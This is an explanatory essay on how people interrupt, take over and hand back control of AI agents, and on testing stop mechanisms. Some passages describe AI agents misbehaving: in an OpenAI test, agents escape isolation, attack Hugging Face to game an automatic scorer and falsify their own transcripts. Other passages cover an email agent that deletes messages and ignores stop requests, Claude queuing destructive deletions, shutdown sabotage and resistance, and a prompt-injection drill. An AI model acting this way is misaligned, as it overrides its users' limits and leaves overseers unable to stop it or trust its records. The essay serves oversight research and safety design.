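| Switching servers | Splits the orders between two databases | Puts all new orders in one database, which may be faulty | Returns the shop to the old database, which lacks some orders |
| Deleting the old database | Saves whatever remains | Destroys the fallback | Possible only from a separate backup |

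Rolling back a system doesn't recall a parcel, refund a card or unsend a confirmation email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats these outside consequences as a separate problem from restoring the system, and suggests measuring what stays unrecovered and what it costs.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers have to choose between aborting immediately, finishing the current step and rolling back, but it doesn't settle which to use. The database example suggests that no single rule works for a whole task. Somebody who understands the task has to define safe stopping points before it begins. In that example, the shop could stop safely before the first server switches, or after the last has switched and the agent has transferred the remaining orders.

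A model that has just made a mistake is a poor choice to bring the task to one of those points. Engineers can instead write two ordinary programs in advance, one that completes the switch and one that reverses it. Pressing stop then blocks the model immediately, and the engineer chooses which program to run.

The stop also has to cancel queued work. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier caught the commands before they ran. If the deletions had already been in another system's queue, blocking further tool calls would not have cancelled them.

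### Taking over the work

Feng and colleagues reviewed 22 agents and distinguished interruption from takeover. Interrupting an agent pauses or stops it, while taking over also gives the user direct control of the task, for example by operating the web browser the agent was using. The engineer who presses stop has only interrupted the move. To take it over, the engineer also needs access to the servers and enough information to continue.

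Some interfaces make it unnecessarily hard to override an agent. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes design agents that block the user while they work, and coding agents that don't take the user's direct changes into account. Such coding agents allow a form of dual input without a warning. If a programmer corrects a line while the agent is still working from an earlier version, the agent may overwrite the correction. The paper's own system lets the user and the agent work at the same time. Its users sometimes copied the unfinished work and continued it elsewhere, or did one of the agent's pending subtasks themselves. Doing a pending subtask is safe only if the agent's plan then marks it as done.

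*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) lists what a person should receive at a handoff: the original request, the log, any partial results, the task's current state and the reason for the handoff. The list is sensible, but Xu's test of it is weak. A monitoring program was supposed to hand failing tasks to a person, and the success rate rose from 76% without the monitor to 84% with it. Only three of 517 runs involved a handoff, far too few to explain the rise. The runs without the monitor lasted about ten millionths of a second each, too short for a language model to have taken part, so they were presumably simulated.

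For the database move, the engineer would also need to know which servers use which database, which orders are missing from each, what the agent has sent to customers and what is still running. An agent's log may be wrong about any of this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza. The log showed three items going into the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Someone taking over should therefore check the system itself and use the log to decide where to look.

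Errors are also hard to find in long logs. The pizza order came from the first of three studies with 12 people each. In the same study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants who returned to a task after doing something else found the log repetitive and hard to follow. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

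Watching an agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate users. Eight of them said they switched between the agent's written plan and its fast-changing screen, and often missed actions as a result. Supervision still helped in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because people ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping does little harm on a shopping site, where the user can start again, but stopping a database move partway could leave the orders split between the old database and the new one.

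### Handing the task back

Some users rarely hand a task back to an agent once they have taken it over. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and resume. The paper defines the handback rate as the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. One group of users stepped in seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. Another stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently gave control back. A low handback rate may reflect distrust, but it may also mean that little work was left.

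Handback can go wrong even when the override went well. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using a simulated drone that crossed a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. The drone received intermittent data on at most three of them at a time, and data on its destination for only half a second in every four and a half. Its controller, which had learned by trial and error, therefore depended on memory. A version without memory succeeded in about 10% of flights, even with three other aircraft instead of ten.

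The researchers compared pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the traffic. In one flight of each pair, the controller steered throughout. In the other, a supervisor, usually another program, replaced the controller's commands for one or two seconds. The controller kept updating its memory during the override, but from a flight path produced by the supervisor's commands. The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds after it, so that they would not count the supervisor's mistakes as the controller's.

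In 15% of the pairs, the overridden drone later collided and the other did not. In 23%, it failed to complete a flight that the other completed. These rates leave out the pairs in which the override helped, so they overstate the net harm.

The overridden drone was also in a different place, which alone could have explained the collisions. The researchers therefore copied its memory into the undisturbed drone without changing that drone's position. Collisions rose by 4.6%, so the altered memory was partly responsible. The new flight path also contributed, and the two effects reinforced each other, because the changed memory altered the drone's steering, which changed what it observed and stored in memory.

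Long overrides did the most harm. In a separate test with a single two-second override, 48% of all pairs had an overridden drone that failed and an undisturbed one that succeeded. With four half-second overrides, which took the same total time, the figure was about 30%.

Clearing the memory at handback made collisions more frequent, because the controller also lost useful information about the traffic. Three other designs worked better. Each gave the controller its last proposed command and indicated whether a supervisor had replaced it. One design fed these facts into the ordinary memory, another stored them in a second memory, and the third used them to adjust how sensor data entered the memory.

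| | Original controller | Three new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collided after handback when the undisturbed drone did not | 15% | 4–6% |
| Failed when the undisturbed drone succeeded | 23% | 7–14% |
| The same failure with a human operator | About 65% | 21–25% |

The original controller had trained with the same kinds of override, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The data in the last row come from one person, who overrode 40 flights with each design. The whole simulation was two-dimensional.

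A language model's memory of a task is mostly text that it rereads, so the drone results are only a loose guide to AI agents. But an agent can easily resume with an outdated record. Suppose the engineer switches all 20 servers back to the old database, repairs the addresses and restarts the agent. Its record still shows 12 servers on the new database, so it switches only the other eight and then deletes the old database, which 12 servers are using.

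Wiping the record would remove the instructions and the list of completed work along with the error. It would be safer to add a note of what the engineer changed and have the harness check every server before the agent's next action. Feng and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have memory that users can inspect and edit, which would let the engineer correct the record directly. The agent should get its credentials back only after these checks, and at first only the ones it needs for the next step.

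### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest dataset on how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

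Anthropic explains that new users approve actions one by one and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't show that people catch more errors. Users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to object to one they could previously have refused. Many interruptions were also ordinary steering. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

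On Anthropic's wider service for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Across all tasks, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If these were evenly spread, an agent that took 500 actions would take four such actions. Claude classified the data, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

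The February figures describe an older way of working, because in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The company justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943.

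Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests. But he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

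In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. This isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people think more carefully about a plan for the whole task than about the fiftieth command.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An agent's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much supervision it will need.

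An independent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people catch errors before they hand work on. Each of the 36 participants worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some visibly failed the automatic checks, and others had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

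Participants readily identified the faulty programs when the failure was visible, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of agents did no better than other participants. The participants could take their time over a finished program, whereas an engineer watching the servers switch has a minute or two.

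A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. It would be unwise to rely on an earlier scare to keep the engineer alert during the database move. Automatically comparing addresses in the two databases could reveal the missing flat numbers before the first server switched.

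## Where the override of AI agents fails

On an ordinary working day, people who supervise AI agents may lack several of the conditions that help a co-pilot take over from a captain. The co-pilot can fly the aircraft, sees the same instruments and usually has at least a few seconds to act. There is only one aircraft to control, and it has no goal that a takeover would block. Even these conditions don't guarantee success. The captain of Air France 447 saw the same instruments as his colleagues, and none of them recognised the stall in time.

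### Supervisors who can't do the task

Both pilots of an airliner are licensed to fly it, but people often give an AI agent a task because they can't do it themselves, or can't do it fast enough. Someone who has never written a program can have an agent build a website, and an engineer can have one correct a million customer addresses, too many to correct by hand. Experience in a related field may give false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their expertise, for instance when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

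A supervisor who can't do the task can still stop the agent, which is enough when stopping is safe, as it is with a half-built website. But stopping the database move partway splits the shop's orders, and a supervisor who doesn't know how to rejoin them would have to ask the same agent to repair the damage.

The supervisor also works from different information, usually a log or a summary, because everything the agent reads and writes is too much to follow live. It can be impossible in practice to tell even why the agent chose one tool over another. The record may also be wrong, because agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, refer to tools that don't exist or leave a failure out of their summary. A supervisor who doubts the record has to check the system itself, much as a pilot who distrusts one display can look at the standby instruments.

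### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent's user has to get the work done and check that the agent does it safely. Much of the checking consists of approving requests, nearly all of them harmless, and after a while people approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's knowledge fresh. With less attention and knowledge, the user approves requests even more readily.

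The paper adds that approvals can also affect the agent, because developers may treat them as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking less likely.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Its best-supported claim is that people lose track of what automation is doing, which decades of out-of-the-loop research support. Its evidence for approval fatigue comes partly from developers' accounts of their own boredom. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which testers refused a planted dangerous command less often late in a session, but people who work in long sessions may differ from those who work in short ones.

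The evidence on lost skills mostly concerns people who use AI, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors did, rather than people who supervise it. A programmer who reads an agent's plans closely might learn from them. The least certain part is the training loop, which the paper calls "potential". The paper cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more often than another person would. This shows that approval isn't always a sign of good judgement, but not that any developer's training has produced agents that are harder to supervise.

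The paper argues that current ways of building and deploying agents harm effective supervision, and that developers should give the supervisor's mental needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. This position goes beyond the evidence, because someone could accept every study the paper cites and still think that the agents' benefits are worth some loss of skill, particularly for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

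One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is still running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than less experienced users do, which may be a sign of adaptation.

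#### Reviewing fewer things with more care

Critics can also reply that the problem is asking people to check everything. If a supervisor can give one hour of close attention a day to an agent that makes 200 requests in that day, each request gets 18 seconds. If an automatic check settles 190 of them, the remaining ten get six minutes each, long enough to look at the affected files or ask a colleague.

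In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which fits this idea. Mitchell and colleagues also accept much of it. Their remedies include automatic checks of anything that needs no human judgement, and review in batches, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. They also suggest that users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. Organisations, they add, could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

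These remedies have drawbacks. Measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so a company that sells agents has a reason to avoid such designs.

Better tools would not be enough, according to the paper, because people seldom study explanations in detail, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong action. This is a good argument against giving a tired supervisor more to read, but a much weaker one against filtering what the supervisor sees. Selective review helps mostly by giving the supervisor less to read.

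### When the person and the AI checker miss the same thing

A filter decides what the supervisor sees, so its mistakes can become the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person misses half of all dangerous actions and an AI checker misses one in ten. If both examine everything and their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05,

or one dangerous action in 20. If the person examines only what the checker flags, any action that the checker misses goes ahead, which is at least one in ten. The person can still prevent false alarms from blocking useful work, but no longer acts as a backup for the checker. This may still be a good bargain if the person was approving nearly everything anyway.

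Even when a person and a classifier both examine every action, their mistakes may not be independent. Figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough test of this. Testers refused 137 (about 15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that it missed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and the most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

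AI assistance can add shared causes of failure. If the same model does the work and checks it, a gap in its training affects both. If the checker reads the agent's log, a false entry misleads the checker, and then the person who relies on the checker's summary. These are common-cause failures, as when a bad airspeed reading reaches both the autopilot and the pilot's display.

A second AI checker built on the same model would therefore add less protection than its error rate alone suggests. An ordinary program that compares the addresses in two databases is a better complement, because it uses different data and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A supervisor can also review a random sample of the actions the checker cleared to estimate how often it clears one wrongly.

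### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on a service they shared, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic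 scorer worked so that they could pass anyway.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which its staff could have stepped in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test in which agents are using a message board, and on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
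| 5 July | After the shared service fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
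| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last related model |

#### What took the time

The agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on one machine. A person who knew what was happening could have stopped the tests in that time. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect the attack with its own agents. Noticing and understanding the problem used far more of the time budget than acting on it.

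But the agents' speed made it harder to notice what they were doing. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take a person 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. A supervisor who checked it once a day would have found a different situation each morning.

OpenAI could have known that something was wrong without reading the whole board. Responders had linked agents to a message board two weeks before the attack. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know in early July that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The Air France captain was in a similar position when he returned to the cockpit and nobody told him that his colleague had been holding the nose up.

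Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The table supports Axios' conclusion for 27 June and 7 July, when staff knew of a problem and let testing continue or resume. By 7 July, however, they had fixed the flaw they knew about, and the agents then found others. The account of the delay comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover OpenAI's response or safeguards.

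#### Stopping a group

An Airbus pilot who presses the priority button shuts out the only other stick, but stopping one agent would have left about 1,200 others on the board. One agent did much of the organising and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments that agents gave one another. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5% and other coordinators had become more active, so stopping it would probably not have ended the attack.

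Revoking an agent's credentials is not enough to stop it if the agent has stored others or gained the means to create them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

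A shared dependency can also make a group of agents easier to stop. Every agent on the board relied on the same service, so taking it offline would have cut them all off at once, without anyone having to identify each one. Doing so would also have stopped legitimate work that used the service. Anyone who runs many agents needs to decide beforehand who may order such a stop, because an on-call employee who sees one odd alert at the weekend may hesitate to halt everyone's tests.

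No override by OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons that METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

#### Investigators who needed AI too

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, although the other had done most of it.

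Some agents had also altered their own records. GPT-5.6 Sol found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which the recorded output of a command was false. The investigators found several more that the model had missed, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. They think the model missed these because the alterations were too complex for it to follow, and nothing suggests that it was protecting other copies of itself. All the alterations they saw were small tests, but they can't rule out that they and the model missed larger ones.

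A common cause can defeat both a person and an AI assistant. Here, the investigators relied on the model because they couldn't read everything, and both relied on transcripts that agents had been able to change. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls. To be independent, a record of what agents do would have to be collected somewhere the agents can't reach.

The incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do and trained the main model to be very persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the company found that its usual product settings could reduce such break-ins to less than 1% of the rate under the test settings. It also found that an AI reviewer it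 offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

Those results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew which behaviour to look for. A reviewer that blocks an action can work without anyone's attention, but one that only raises a flag depends on somebody deciding to act, as the alert of 27 June did.

### An email agent that kept deleting

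An override can also fail when a supervisor is watching a single agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory (Fortune, 2026), gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

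Willison's blog reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Yue attributes the deletions to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the harness replaces older text with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believes that compaction removed the instruction. She thought her diagnosis might be incomplete. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but suspected that she had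 missed one.

If she is right, she and the agent were working from different instructions, and nothing on her screen showed this. The approval requirement existed only as text for the model to read. If the harness had withheld the delete command until she approved, losing the text would have done no harm.

#### Why the stop messages failed

Yue's stop messages seem to have failed for a different reason. The harness probably didn't recognise them as orders to stop and treated them as ordinary conversation. A code change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier tests covered single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait", so the single word "stop" might have worked. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) issued a new version, and its release notes list more phrases that count as an order to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The notes don't mention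 Yue's case, but two of the new phrases match her messages exactly.

An ordinary message sent while the agent is working may reach the model late. OpenClaw's documentation describes several settings for handling such messages. In one, the model receives the message only after the tools already running have finished. In others, the message waits until a later turn. Another setting aborts the current work. In her account, Yue doesn't say which setting she was using.

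The new version still requires the whole message to match a stop phrase, because "don't stop until you've finished" also contains the word "stop". But people in a hurry write what comes to mind, just as a frightened pilot grabs the stick before thinking of the priority button. On the original 737 MAX, pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural response to a falling nose, didn't interrupt MCAS either. A stop button on the phone would have avoided the need to interpret a sentence, provided that it acted on the harness instead of sending the model another message.

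Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a strict rule to get her approval before acting. The saved rule is also text, so it may prevent a repeat but can't force the agent to comply.

### Why an agent might not yield

Nothing in Yue's account suggests that the agent resisted her. An autopilot doesn't resist either, although it can be hard to switch off. An agent that chooses its actions to reach a goal raises a further problem, because being stopped usually prevents it from reaching that goal.

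#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an AI agent would accept being switched off. The agent aims to do what is best for its user but doesn't know whether the action it is considering would benefit them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user either permit it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The agent's choices are then worth:

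- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting a perfect judge decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best to leave the decision to the user, because the judge permits the good action and prevents the bad one. If the judge is wrong one time in five in either direction, the value of deferring falls to

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

This is still better than either alternative. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, a perfect judge adds

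E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the agent believes possible. The first term is the value when the judge prevents every harmful outcome. The second is the best the agent can do alone, by acting or switching itself off. The difference is never negative, and it is positive only if the agent thinks that the action could turn out either way.

An agent that is certain therefore has no reason to defer. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and asking a perfect judge are both worth 10. Asking a judge who sometimes makes mistakes is worth less, because the judge may wrongly stop the action.

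| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect judge decide | Let a judge decide who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the fallible judge, the agent does better by acting alone once its probability passes about 0.89. This is reasonable if the probability is accurate, but in this model an overconfident agent has the least reason to accept an override, although it needs one most. If the agent puts the probability at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, it acts at once, which is worth −2, when deferring would have been worth 3.2.

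Tired supervisors weaken the case for deferring as well. Suppose that the judge approves 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones. These rates come loosely from the Claude Code figures for ordinary requests and for the planted dangerous command. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.97 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.86 × (−20) ≈ −1.1.

The agent would do better to switch itself off. Approval fatigue therefore makes the supervisor's decision less informative to an agent whose goal is to do the right thing, as well as making the supervisor less likely to catch an error.

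The game assumes that the agent's only goal is the user's benefit and that the agent can't influence the judge. If an agent could present a bad action persuasively, the judge would approve it and the user would not be protected. Current language models also don't choose actions by doing calculations like these, so the result is more useful as a guide to what designers should aim for than as a forecast of how a particular agent will behave.

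#### Learning from interruptions

An agent that accepts one interruption may still learn to avoid later ones. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in agents that learn from rewards. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but people have to interrupt the robot when it is outside in the rain. If the interruptions reduce its reward, the robot may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

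Suppose the robot earns 6 for sorting, 10 for fetching from outside, and nothing for an interrupted trip (these rewards are invented). If people interrupt half of its trips, fetching earns an average of 5, so the robot learns to prefer sorting. The interruptions were meant to protect the robot from rain, but they also lead it to choose sorting in dry weather.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's choices, not as part of the task it is learning. Some learning methods already do this. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is fetching, worth 10. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that followed, so interrupted trips pull its estimate down to 5. Orseau and Armstrong show how a small change to Sarsa removes this effect.

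The proofs describe how the agent behaves after unlimited experience, and they require it to keep exploring and to go uninterrupted often enough to learn the task. They also assume that the interruption works when somebody orders it. The result therefore shows how to remove one incentive to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't provide the off switch or show that the person will notice when to use it.

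The proofs don't cover a common way of training language models, in which developers reinforce whole sequences of actions that earned a reward. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a restriction to finish a task. Similar training could plausibly teach an agent to get round a stop that keeps it from earning a reward, though OpenAI's report doesn't demonstrate this.

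#### Competing explanations

Some agents have disabled monitoring or resisted shutdown in tests or internal use. They may treat a stop as an obstacle because training rewarded them for completing tasks. Unclear instructions could also cause this behaviour, if an agent is told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but not which takes priority. A model may also have learned to imitate stories in which machines resist shutdown, especially when a test resembles one. A more worrying possibility is that some models value their own continued operation.

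These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions would help with ambiguity but would do little if training had made staying switched on one of the model's goals. Tests often can't distinguish between the explanations, because the observed behaviour is the same. Developers also design many tests to provoke resistance, so the rates in those tests don't show how often resistance would occur in ordinary work.

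An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it was pursuing a passing score or trying to avoid being overridden. In every case METR saw of an agent at Hugging Face reasoning about altering its record, the agent's stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, and none mentioned deceiving people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. These findings fit the first explanation better. But research cited by Mitchell and colleagues has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove an action, so it can't settle the question alone.

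Whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or valued its own operation may matter less to the person trying to stop it than to the researcher. A stop mechanism that the agent cannot interfere with would work in either case. An altered record misleads a human reader whether or not the agent had that reader in mind.

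## Testing an override before relying on it

Even if an agent can't interfere with its stop button, the button has to work when somebody needs it, and somebody has to press it in time. To find out whether both will happen, an organisation has to stage failures. It chooses the failures and sets a pass criterion for each. It then tests the mechanism, tests people without warning, tests under load, restores normal service, and repeats the tests whenever the system changes.

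### Choosing failures and pass criteria

Aviation regulators specify some failures in advance. For example, the manufacturer of a large airliner has to show that the aircraft can keep flying and land safely with a flight control jammed in a position pilots normally use. Separating the two columns with the breakout mechanism isn't enough, because the free column might still give the pilot too little control to land.

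An AI agent needs equally concrete criteria. In this invented example, a hospital group uses six agents to order medicines for its four hospitals. They read stock figures and send orders to wholesalers, who accept cancellations for ten minutes. The agents can start helper agents, so 60 may be running at busy times. One duty pharmacist supervises them all.

| Staged failure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
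| One hospital's stock figures freeze, so the agents order too much | The pharmacist stops the agents and cancels the orders within ten minutes of the first one |
| The duty pharmacist doesn't respond | A second pharmacist takes over within three minutes |
| An agent keeps working after a stop order | No agent can send an order more than 30 seconds after the stop |
| The hospital's login system fails | The pharmacist can still stop the agents |
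| The AI supplier withdraws its service | The hospitals receive all critical medicines for 72 hours |

If 12 pharmacists try the first drill and take six minutes on average, but one takes 14, the hospital has failed its own criterion. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, which is about military systems, likewise warns that an average can hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline.

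The article also recommends reducing a system's permissions when nobody has reliable evidence that a stop worked, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. This is sensible wherever a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" in late 2026, in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has lost its access to other systems and stopped acting. The article recommends that organisations withhold system access until they are sure an agent will obey, so the first drills have to use a copy of the real system.

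Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a similar drill. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, leaves some queued and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and any delegated tasks stopped, the credentials no longer work and the logs recorded it all.

In the hospital's version, the tester could have an agent prepare ten dummy orders, with three waiting in a queue and two assigned to a helper agent. After the stop, the tester would check the wholesalers' records for orders that still arrived, because the hospital's screen might show that everything has stopped while the helper keeps sending orders through another service.

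Tsipursky adds a test in which the agent has to summarise a document containing a hostile instruction, perhaps disguised as a new company policy. For the hospital, this could be a supplier's price list with an instruction to send future orders to a different address. The agent passes if it treats the instruction as part of the document, and the hospital passes if its own system would have blocked the address even if the agent had obeyed.

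Drills with one agent can miss what a group will do, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, tested whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the researchers saw this in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs, across 17 models. The set-ups were artificial, so the rates don't predict what happens in a hospital, but they are a good reason for the drill to include any agent that coordinates others, and for the stop order not to pass through that agent.

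The organisation that built the control shouldn't be the only one to test it. Tsipursky suggests having an outside evaluator confirm that access ends. Feng and colleagues want policymakers to work with AI safety institutes and independent evaluators on ways to verify that controls in an agent's interface behave as expected.

### Testing people who have had no warning

Aviation rules require flight deck equipment that trained crews can use safely and that helps them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers check this partly by watching pilots use the equipment in simulators and flight. These pilots need to resemble those who will fly the aircraft. A company test pilot knows the design and expects trouble, so a fast response from one is weak evidence that a tired airline crew would respond as quickly.

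#### What Boeing assumed

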